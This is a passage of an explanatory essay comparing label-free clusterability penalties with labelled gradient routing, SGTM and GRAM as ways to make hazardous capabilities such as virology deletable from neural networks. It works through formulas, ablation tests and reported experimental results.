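# Label-free clustering and labelled gradient routing as ways to make a hazardous capability removable

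## What removal asks of a network, and what labels can do

Capability removal is the attempt to produce a neural network that lacks one ability, such as advanced virology, but keeps the rest. A capability here is the ability to do one kind of task, and researchers mostly measure it by how well a language model predicts text from one domain. The motive for removal is that some knowledge is dual-use. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccines. The knowledge needed to make them overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons, so a developer has reason both to offer it and to withhold it. The developer could give the public a model without the virology and give vetted laboratories a model with it, but training two large models is expensive. It would be cheaper to train one model and ensure during training that the virology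 ends up in a part the developer can delete.

There are two main proposals for making a hazardous capability removable. One rewards the network during training for splitting into weakly connected groups of neurons, and uses no information about the data's subject matter. The other labels pieces of training data by domain, and uses the labels to decide which part of the network learns from which data. Judging between them requires some understanding of how networks learn and what counts as removing a capability.

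### Why ordinary training spreads a capability out

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights are the adjustable part, and a large language model has billions of them.

Training starts from random weights. At each step the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the word that really came next shrinks. If the network gave that word a probability of 1/4, the loss is −ln(1/4), about 1.39; certainty would have made it 0. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Gradient descent then moves every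 weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry for that weight

Repeating this many times over a very large body of text produces a working model. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specialized set of text.

Nothing in the training procedure confines virology to one part of the network. A paragraph about viral replication produces a nonzero gradient for nearly every weight used in the prediction, so nearly all of those weights change. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that artificial networks are less modular than brains because of a symmetry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the penalties developers usually add to it, so training does not favour a tidy arrangement over a jumbled one. This symmetry does not explain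 why a single neuron would serve several tasks.

That sharing is a harder problem than scattering, because a developer with good enough tools could track down scattered virology neurons. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more repeated 128 times, so that the models memorized the repeated ones. In a second version, the repeated stories came with random strings of tokens attached (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then tried to locate and delete the neurons responsible for the memorizing. Deleting the memorized stories damaged the model's general ability more than deleting the random strings did. They attribute this to gradient descent storing natural text by reusing features that already serve general language. For a simplified linear network, they prove under some assumptions that training does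 not arrive at the solution that keeps memorization separate from general language ability. The experiments tested memorized stories rather than capabilities, but reuse probably matters at least as much for a subject like virology, which rests on molecular biology and ordinary English.

Training a network for a wanted ability sometimes gives it an unwanted one too. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to compress and redraw the handwritten digits 0 to 4. They found that its compressed codes also allowed good redrawings of 5 to 9, which the network had never seen.

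### Three conditions, and how to check them

A cluster is a group of neurons that a developer can delete as a unit. A capability is removable if it is contained in one cluster, that cluster contains little else, and a short fine-tuning run cannot restore the capability after the cluster is deleted.

The conditions on what the cluster contains are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. A cluster that makes up the whole network contains the virology, and a cluster of one neuron contains little unrelated to virology.

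Experimenters test removability by ablation, which means deleting the cluster after training or, equivalently, setting its output to zero. They then measure the loss on forget data (data for the capability to be removed) and on retain data (data for everything that should survive). Ablation should raise the forget loss sharply and the retain loss very little. Because a given rise in loss means different things in different subjects, Roland and colleagues convert losses into a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run at which the ordinary model reaches the same loss. A ratio of 1 means full ability, while a ratio of 0.1 on virology means that the ablated model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did a tenth of the way through its training.

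Deleting a cluster can harm a network's other capabilities even when the cluster contains only the capability meant to be removed. In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues allowed repeated stories to change only a designated set of neurons, allowed all other stories to change only the remaining neurons, and then deleted the designated set. General performance fell, and it fell further the longer the network had trained. The remaining neurons had learned alongside the designated ones and had come to depend on their output, an effect that Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, guard against this by switching the cluster off whenever the network trains on data labelled as retain data.

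The usual standard for how badly the ablated model should do on the forget data is data filtering, which means removing that data before training so that the network never learns from it. A compute ratio of zero is the wrong target. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses a list of suspicious terms drawn from a collection of biology papers. It lets through any document containing fewer than two of those terms, which was over 90% of the corpus. In the fuller version of the pipeline, a small text classifier then selects which of the other documents to discard. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

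Even a filtered model, trained without any data on a topic, keeps much of the ability to predict text about it. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories sorted by topic, with a deletable module for each of four topics. A separate model that had never seen a story about deadlines still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on such stories, because predicting them mostly takes the same abilities as predicting any story. The modular model, with its deadline module deleted, reached 0.61. It was also slightly worse on the general stories, at 0.94 against 0.96, so its lower figure on deadline stories does not show better removal.

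Filtering sets the standard, but it requires a separate training run for every version of the model that the developer wants to offer, and it works only on forget data that somebody has identified.

### Removing and suppressing

A model that fails every virology question may contain no knowledge of virology, or it may contain plenty and not use it. Only the first case counts as removal. Cloud and colleagues aim for a model that lacks the internal mechanisms for a task, not just one that performs poorly on it.

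Most safeguards that take little compute suppress a capability without removing it. Training a chatbot to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. The same seems true of much "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to make it forget. One unlearning method runs gradient descent backwards to raise the loss on the target data. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* reports that the target data still produces a distinct pattern of activity inside models treated this way, and that the models then suppress the related output. *GRIP* (2026) describes a version of the problem in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each word. The usual unlearning methods alter the component that chooses the experts, so queries on the forbidden subject go to experts that lack the relevant knowledge, while the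 experts that contain it stay unchanged.

An elicitation test is meant to tell the two cases apart. The experimenter fine-tunes the model on a little forget data and sees how much of the capability returns. One can fix the amount of data and measure the recovery, as Roland and colleagues do with 512 sequences, about half a million tokens. Or one can fix the recovery and measure the data. Shilov and colleagues took the second course with models trained on English Wikipedia and aimed at removing biology. They counted the tokens of biology that each model needed before it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

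| How biology was taken out | Tokens needed to bring it back |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Deleting a designated cluster | 92 million |

The unlearned model relearned biology about seven times faster than the model with a deleted cluster, as one would expect if unlearning had left most of the biology knowledge in place.

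*Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, raises the objection that fine-tuning might teach the model something new, even with little data, so that the test finds capabilities that were not there before. The comparison with filtering largely answers this objection. A well-filtered model has very little biology to revive, so it must mostly be learning afresh during fine-tuning, and an ablated model that recovers no faster shows no sign of hidden knowledge. But filtered models also recover with enough data, so "nothing a short fine-tuning can bring back" always depends on how much fine-tuning is allowed. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted as much as 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text related to biological threats, yet they could use the same sort of information when it appeared in the prompt, because removal only affects what the weights contain.

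### Three jobs for a label

A method can use labels for at least three purposes: to decide which data belongs together, to decide which cluster receives that data, and to find the right cluster after training. People call methods "label-free" or "supervised" without distinguishing these purposes, but a method may need labels for one and not another.

Labels are easiest to replace when the job is grouping. The research institute Ai2 objects to sorting a training corpus by subject in advance, because the labels are ambiguous and expensive and because the choice of subjects fixes the model's structure before training. *EMO* (2026) uses document boundaries instead, making all the words in a document share a small pool of experts, on the assumption that a document tends to stick to its subject. *GradientSpace* (2025) groups examples whose gradients point in similar directions and trains a separate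 small add-on to the network for each group. Neither method needs anyone to define biology, but a developer who wanted to delete biology from such a model would still need some biology text to find the part that handles it.

*SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) uses labels for all three jobs. Its image classifier has 20 parallel branches, and the images fall into 20 labelled categories. A fixed table assigns each category to a branch, which is given more weight in the output for that category than any other branch. After training, Wang and Lei switched off each branch in turn and measured how much accuracy each category lost. For 68% of the categories, switching off the assigned branch caused the largest loss, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Assigning a capability to a branch therefore does not guarantee that it ends up there, and checking whether it did requires labelled test data.

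Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, need labels only after training. They train with a clusterability loss, a term that rewards the network for keeping its connection weight inside clusters, regardless of what the data is about. They then use class labels to test whether a cluster is sufficient for a given class of image, by running the network with only that cluster switched on, and whether it is necessary, by running the network with only that cluster switched off.

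Labels that steer training have to cover at least part of the training corpus, whereas labels for finding a cluster after training need to cover only a test set, which takes much less work. But labels applied after training can only find a separation that training has already produced. If the virology is spread over all the clusters, even a perfect test set can only be used to detect the problem, not to fix it.

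### The tool and the source of the assignment

The two main proposals differ in their tools as well as in their use of labels. One adds a penalty to the loss, and the other masks the gradients to block or scale the updates that a piece of data would make to certain weights. Either tool can be used with groups defined by labels or with groups found by the method itself.

The clusterability loss is a penalty that needs no labels. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which defines clusterability by the learned weights alone. Golechha and colleagues fix the groups in advance by cutting each layer into equal blocks of neurons, and training determines what each block does. Gradient routing, in the form Cloud and colleagues gave it, uses labels to decide which gradients to mask.

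The other two combinations get less attention. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, use a penalty with labels. They work with image classifiers, and their aim is to let engineers reuse parts of a trained network, as they would reuse parts of a program. A small added component estimates which kernels (groups of weights that detect a local pattern) the network uses for each image. Two extra terms then join the ordinary classification loss:

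total loss = classification loss + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss

The cohesion loss falls when images of the same class use the same kernels, and the coupling loss rises when images of different classes share kernels. α and β weight the two terms. Class labels thus determine which images should share kernels, but not which kernels those will be, so Qi and colleagues have to find them afterwards, again with labelled images. The part of the network needed for one class contained about 15% of the kernels, and accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) applies similar penalties to neuron outputs.

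*Learn to be Unlearned* creates a mask without labels. An algorithm groups the training data by meaning, and a small trained router selects which block of weights gets the main update from each group. The method is meant for forgetting particular training examples, and its last step is ordinary unlearning confined to one block rather than deleting the block.

| | Labels settle the assignment | The method forms its own groups |
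|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the loss | Cohesion and coupling losses (Qi and colleagues) | Clusterability loss (Golechha and colleagues) |
| Mask on the gradients | Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues) | Masks driven by learned data clusters (*Learn to be Unlearned*) |

Label-free clustering and labelled gradient routing are at opposite corners of this table, so they differ in both the tool and the source of the assignment. If gradient routing removed virology more cleanly in a direct comparison, the cause could be the labels or the masks. Finding out which would require running at least one of the neighbouring combinations on the same task.

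## The case for letting clusters form without labels

Gradient routing requires developers to know before training which capabilities they may later want to delete. The larger models of Roland and colleagues have modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (their example of specialized code) because those are the four domains the researchers labelled. Suppose someone discovers a year after training that one of these models is good at designing a kind of toxin no one had considered. The model would have no module for that capability, and adding one in the same way would require labelling new data and training again.

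If a network had already split into nearly independent clusters, its owner would not have to decide in advance what to remove. The owner could wait for a hazard to come to light, use a small set of test questions to find the cluster responsible, and delete it. Golechha and colleagues designed their clusterability loss mainly to make networks easier to interpret, and they mention control of harmful behaviour only as a future use, so the case for using it to remove capabilities is partly an extrapolation from their work.

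Filtering also requires someone to label every piece of training data as harmless or harmful, which is expensive and probably somewhat inaccurate, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Shilov and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology, which found 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. Running such a filter takes little compute, but deciding what counts as hazardous is harder, and a developer has to do it again for each new hazard. Harmful passages also occur inside otherwise harmless documents, so a label on the whole document is wrong about some of its text.

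The argument from unforeseen hazards matters for hazardous capabilities that developers have not listed. It is weak for virology, because developers already know they want to be able to remove it.

### Networks as graphs

Whether a network splits easily depends on its weights, and Filan and colleagues measured this by treating the network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, each connection is a line between two points, and the thickness of the line is the absolute value of the connection's weight. Suppose we divide the neurons into k groups. The normalized cut, or n-cut, is then

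n-cut = sum over all groups of (thickness of lines leaving the group ÷ thickness of all line-ends attached to the group)

A low n-cut means the groups have strong connections inside and weak ones between them. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group.

Finding the best grouping is computationally intractable, so Filan and colleagues used a standard approximation called spectral clustering. Because any uneven set of weights will allow some grouping that looks good, they compared the trained network's n-cut with that of copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

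Trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then pruned the networks, deleting weak connections until only 10% remained. With four groups, the networks' average n-cut was 1.84, against 2.04 for the shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its copies. Large image classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clusterable than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies.

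The differences are consistent but small. An n-cut of 1.84 with four groups means that 46% of a group's connection weight leads out of it, compared with 51% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Someone who deleted a group from such a network could not expect the rest to work as before.

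The earlier version also contains evidence that clusterability comes from learning and not just from running gradient descent. Networks trained on random images with random labels, which they failed to learn, were no more clusterable before pruning than untrained networks. After pruning, all ten networks that memorized a smaller set of random images were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies.

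Filan and colleagues went on to train networks for clusterability. Their penalty uses the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the graph. These are numbers that indicate how easily the graph comes apart: if the k-th smallest is close to zero, the graph divides easily into k groups. They change smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can lower them. Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of a small network that classified digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They measured these n-cuts with 12 groups, so the values are higher than those above:

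| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| With penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| With penalty, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut without reducing accuracy. But the penalized networks were harder to split than shuffled copies of themselves, so the improvement came from the weights' sizes, not their arrangement. In the pruned networks, the arrangement did help, but accuracy was almost four percentage points lower.

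Filan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation because it is applied only once, before training. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, strengthened connections between neurons with the same tag, weakened those between neurons with different tags, and then trained as usual. This increased clusterability in simple fully connected networks with no loss of accuracy, but was much less effective in convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images.

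### A loss computed from the weights

The eigenvalue penalty does not specify which neurons belong together, so the groups can change throughout training. Golechha and colleagues fix the groups at the start, which makes the calculation much simpler. Their method applies to a weight matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the weight from input neuron i to output neuron j. It has four steps:

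1. Cut the input neurons into k equal blocks of neighbours, and do the same with the output neurons. The first input block and the first output block form the first cluster, and so on.
2. Compute the clusterability C, which is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all squared weights.
3. Subtract C, multiplied by a constant λ, from the ordinary prediction loss (the cross-entropy). If there are several matrices, add up their values of C first.
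4. Train by gradient descent on the result.

In symbols:

total loss = cross-entropy − λC

The paper gives the formula once with a minus sign and once with a plus. Since gradient descent lowers the loss, only the version with the minus sign rewards clusterability. Golechha and colleagues report results for λ = 40 and found them stable across other values of λ.

Consider a matrix with four inputs, four outputs and two clusters. The first cluster contains inputs and outputs 1 and 2, and the second contains inputs and outputs 3 and 4. Weights inside clusters are 1 and weights between clusters are 0.5:

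| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Input 2** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Input 3** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Input 4** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The squares of the eight inside weights add up to 8. The squares of the eight cross weights are 0.25 each and add up to 2. So C = 8/10 = 0.8. If all sixteen weights were equal, C would be 8/16 = 0.5. In general, equal weights give C = 1/k, because the clusters cover 1/k of the matrix. This is the level to expect by chance.

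The effect of the loss on a single weight w follows from differentiating C. If S is the sum of all squared weights, then

rate of change of C = 2w(1 − C)/S for a weight inside a cluster

rate of change of C = −2wC/S for a weight between clusters

In the example these are 0.04 and −0.08. The clusterability term therefore makes inside weights larger and cross weights smaller, while the cross-entropy penalizes any change that harms prediction. The clusterability term shrinks a cross weight in proportion to its size, so the effect fades as the weight approaches zero. As a result, C can get very close to 1 while many small connections between clusters remain.

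Squaring also prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling out. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had used the plain weights, which can cancel out.

C is calculated from the network's weights without using any data or labels, so the same weights give the same C whatever the network was trained on. Training an image classifier this way still requires class labels for the cross-entropy loss, just as training a language model requires the next word. The method doesn't specify which cluster should learn about viruses, or that any cluster should.

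Golechha and colleagues looked for natural clusters before choosing arbitrary ones. There were too many possible groupings to check them all, so they applied spectral clustering to either the weights or the gradients. They tried gradients on the idea that weights which change together during training probably belong together. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, even a division into two clusters gave a C of only about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Clusters based on gradients gave training with the new loss a slightly better start, but the advantage did not last, so they settled for equal blocks of neighbouring neurons.

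The symmetry that Liu and colleagues describe helps explain why arbitrary blocks work. The neurons in a layer of an untrained network are interchangeable, so it should not matter which of them share a cluster. This reasoning does not apply to a trained network, whose neurons already have roles that may not match arbitrary blocks.

### How far networks can be separated

Small networks can reach almost complete separation. In the 2024 experiments, Golechha and colleagues trained image classifiers for one ordinary pass through the data, then for ten more with the added loss. Clusterability reached 0.99, and performance was similar to the original model's. In the later work, a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind language models) learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. It solved the task completely, and all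 its components became fully clusterable.

For language models, Golechha and colleagues started from finished models and fine-tuned them with the clusterability loss. The figures for Pythia-70m, an open model with 70 million parameters, show how much two rounds of fine-tuning can change:

| Clusters (k) | Chance level | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
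| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

One can translate these values into the strength of the remaining connections. If a typical cross weight is r times as large as a typical inside weight, then

C = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

With four clusters, a C of 0.97 gives an r of about 0.11. Connections between clusters are then about a ninth as strong as those within clusters, but there are three times as many.

Despite these figures, Pythia's four clusters were still connected. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's information separately. In the language models, Golechha and colleagues applied the loss only to the feed-forward matrices, so information could still pass between clusters through attention. They also measured how clusterable each matrix in GPT-2 small, an older language model, could become before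 predictions got worse. In every layer but the first, the matrix leading into the feed-forward part could become more clusterable than the matrix leading out of it.

The method takes little compute. The time needed to compute C for a matrix is proportional to the number of weights in it, and the calculation doesn't require finding eigenvalues or searching for groups.

### Why function might follow wiring

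Separate wiring is useful for removal only if it also separates abilities. One reason to expect that it will is that it reduces interference. If C were exactly 1 for every matrix in a simple layered network, and the blocks matched from one layer to the next, the clusters would be k smaller networks running side by side and meeting only at the output. Deleting one would leave the internal computation of the others unchanged. The co-adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues found could not arise between clusters inside such a network, although the final output could still depend on the summed contributions of several clusters.

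The loss also penalizes communication between clusters. If two computations need each other's results, the network can reach a lower loss by having both in the same cluster, while unrelated computations can be in different clusters without increasing the loss. The independent parts of a task should therefore tend to end up in different clusters.

Tasks whose parts are known provide some evidence for this. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images belonged to the same class, which was also the correct answer. In the other, the two classes were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so it helped to process each image separately before combining the results. Networks trained on the second version were more clusterable than those trained on the first when each was compared with its shuffled copies, but not in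 absolute terms.

Liu and colleagues obtained a clearer separation with a penalty on wiring length. They gave each neuron a position in space and penalized each connection according to its length and strength. They also occasionally swapped neurons within a layer when this shortened the wiring. One network had to compute two formulas from four inputs, the first using inputs 2 and 4 and the second using inputs 1 and 3. The trained network consisted of two parallel parts, one for each formula, although Liu and colleagues had not specified which inputs belonged to which formula. Its prediction error rose only from 0.0058 to 0.0074. Their motive resembles the argument from unforeseen hazards, because building modules in by hand requires knowing the structure of the problem beforehand.

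*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports a similar effect with a penalty inspired by random noise in neural signals. As a parameter of the penalty rose from 0 to 2, the network's connections increasingly matched the separate parts of its task. The same penalty left the connections dense in a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. A label-free penalty can therefore recover the structure of a task in some kinds of network but not others. The tasks in these experiments were built with clean divisions, whereas virology shares much of its content with the rest of biology.

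Clustering also seems to shrink the part of a network that a task uses. Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that did not help recognize a given class of image and counted those that remained, which they call the effective circuit for that class. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those in clustered networks. On handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 8% to 68%, depending on the digit. A smaller circuit is easier to study and probably overlaps less with others. But a small circuit could still be spread across several clusters, and then deleting one cluster would not remove it cleanly.

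They also offer a mathematical argument that clustering would narrow the search for a particular feature. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Leaving out a constant in the exponent, a layer of n neurons has room for about eⁿ of them, while k separate clusters of n/k neurons have room for only about k × e^(n/k), which would leave far fewer candidates to consider. However, the smaller count covers only features that lie within a single cluster, and the training loss does not prevent a network from spreading a feature across several.

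The most direct support for the view came from the 2024 paper, in which Golechha and colleagues reported that individual clusters had specialized in particular image classes. A July 2025 revision of the later paper withdrew that claim, and Roland and colleagues now cite the method as producing smaller circuits without making clusters more specialized.

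## The case for using labels to direct where learning happens

The clusterability loss does not specify what each cluster should learn. Supporters of labels see no reason to leave this open when the developer already knows which capability must be removable. The developer can pick some neurons before training, let them learn from virology text, and limit how much the other neurons learn from it. Nobody then has to search the trained network for its virology knowledge. Cloud and colleagues call this "mechanistic supervision". It uses data to shape a network's outputs, as ordinary training does, and also to shape which part of the network produces them.

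Gradient descent changes a weight only through its updates, so a weight that never receives an update from virology text can learn virology only from other text, though it may still learn a good deal that way. Cloud and colleagues argue that general biology overlaps with the knowledge needed for biological weapons, so filtering out only weapons material might not be enough, and filtering out everything relevant would make the model useless for biology. They hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities, but they accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that rely on the same knowledge.

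### Masks that depend on the data

Each training step has two halves. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction layer by layer. In the backward pass, the training software starts from the loss and works back through the layers to find how much each neuron's output affected it. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient along each connection by a mask weight α, which depends on the piece of data:

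gradient at neuron v = sum over all neurons u that v feeds into of (α × gradient at u × rate of change of u with v)

An α of 1 gives ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the gradient. Values in between slow learning, and negative values move the weights in the direction that raises the loss.

The implementation takes a few lines, because common machine-learning software has a stop-gradient function. This function returns its input unchanged but lets no gradient back through:

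```
for each layer:
    act = layer(x)
    x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(act)
```

The two terms add up to act, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so the mask scales the gradient. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the mask for virology text is (0, 0, 1, 1). All four neurons help predict the next word of a virology paper, but the weights leading into neurons 1 and 2 receive no gradient from it.

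Cloud and colleagues first tried this on the digit-redrawing network, which compresses each image into a code of 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the top half of the code and 5–9 to the bottom half. To check the separation, they trained another small network to redraw all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for 5–9 and 0.32 for 0–4, where it drew almost the same picture every time.

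The masks could not do this without a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code, which discourages the network from storing more than it has to. The error was 0.13 for both sets of digits with the penalty alone, and the two sets also had equal errors with the masks alone. The same design separated the classes of a 100-class photograph collection, but accuracy fell considerably. Networks tend to learn features that many classes share, and masks have to work against that tendency.

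For language models, Cloud and colleagues use a recipe with three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the whole network from scratch. On forget data, let the new neurons learn normally, and slow or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

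They tested the recipe by training a model with 28 million parameters on a collection of children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers and set the masks word by word. For "tree", which appeared only in forget stories, the mask weight on the original neurons was −0.75. For "the", which is common in all the stories, training was ordinary. The mask weight for "bird" was between these two.

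When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forget stories. Gradient routing, after a correction for the general damage it had done, only matched RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representation of the forget data. The routed model was also worse on the retain stories, and it got worse as Cloud and colleagues routed more data. Gradient routing beat filtering only when some forget stories lacked labels.

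In a larger test on virology itself, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology samples, the rises shrank to 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web text. This comparison made the method look better than it was, because the repair used about 4,000 passages of web text and the retraining used only two of biology. In a later version, they retrained the model on the original training mixture, and the remaining rise for biology was about 0.1. The virology was therefore somewhat concentrated in the chosen neurons, but a developer who deleted them could not have released the model without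 repairing it first.

### Masking weights instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues trace much of this damage to the place where the mask acts. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer has one weight matrix leading into its hidden neurons and another leading out of them. If x is the input, h the hidden neurons' output and y the result, then

h = f(W₁x) and y = W₂h

where f is a simple function applied to each neuron. Gradient routing in its original form masks the gradient at h. The gradient for W₂ depends on the gradient at y and the value of h, so the mask does not touch it, and W₂ keeps learning from forget data even where it should not. Yet the mask does block the gradient on its way back to x, which distorts the updates of all the earlier layers. The mask is too weak in one place and too disruptive in another.

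Their method, selective gradient masking or SGTM, computes every gradient normally and only then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. It treats data in three ways:

| Data | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Designated part only |
| Labelled retain | Everything except the designated part | Everything except the designated part |
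| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

The Wikipedia experiment used a 254-million-parameter model. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues designated 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article one topic label, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. A tenth of the non-biology articles served as labelled retain data and the rest as unlabelled data.

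They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models saw more of the remaining articles. To make the losses comparable, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes and estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. The table gives this as a fraction of the full training computation:

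| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept far more of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but it was also the only method that made the model worse on general subjects, by about 5%. Shilov and colleagues emphasize that at any given loss on the retained subjects, SGTM had the highest loss on biology. A developer who cares a lot about medicine might prefer the weak filter, which kept 0.93 of the related knowledge and removed only slightly less biology. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military history as the target.

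The original form of gradient routing did much worse on this task. Its final losses on both biology and the retained subjects were about the same as the weakly filtered model's a fifth of the way through training.

Deleting neurons might raise a model's loss without removing much knowledge, simply by making biology words extremely improbable. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary before measuring any loss. They also found that the loss had risen moderately across many biology tokens rather than enormously on a few.

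SGTM could have resisted fine-tuning simply because it was a worse model overall, since such a model may relearn everything slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance was about as low as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially.

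A developer who wants to serve vetted laboratories also needs the complete model to be good at biology. The standard version of SGTM failed here, scoring only 0.15 on the same scale before ablation, presumably because so few neurons cannot learn a whole subject on their own. Shilov and colleagues then designated 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update the shared embeddings, which turn words into numbers, and the shared matrices leading out of the hidden neurons. This model scored 0.70 on biology before ablation and 0.12 after it. Its general performance was slightly better than an ordinary model's. The looser isolation made the complete model much more useful but the ablated model somewhat less safe.

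### A shared core and one module per domain

Roland and colleagues turn this trade-off into a setting. Their method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, gives each feed-forward layer a large core and one small module for each domain. The layer's output is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned component that chooses among the modules. Labels choose the module during training, and the developer chooses afterwards. Natively unlearnable models, developed at the same time, apply a similar idea to large numbers of individual facts.

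Two probabilities control the training:

- On text from a labelled domain, such as virology, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the text. The core learns from it only with a certain probability, which was 0.3 in the experiments on stories and 0.5 in the main experiments on real domains. The core here includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention parts and the embeddings.
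- On general text, the core always predicts and always learns. With a probability of 0.5 for stories and 0.2 for real domains, one randomly chosen module joins in and learns too.

Roland and colleagues judge these settings by the compute ratio. They record an ordinary model's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it:

loss after s steps = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data, and this α has nothing to do with the mask weight. Solving for s gives the number of steps that corresponds to any loss:

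s = (A / loss)^(1/α) − s₀

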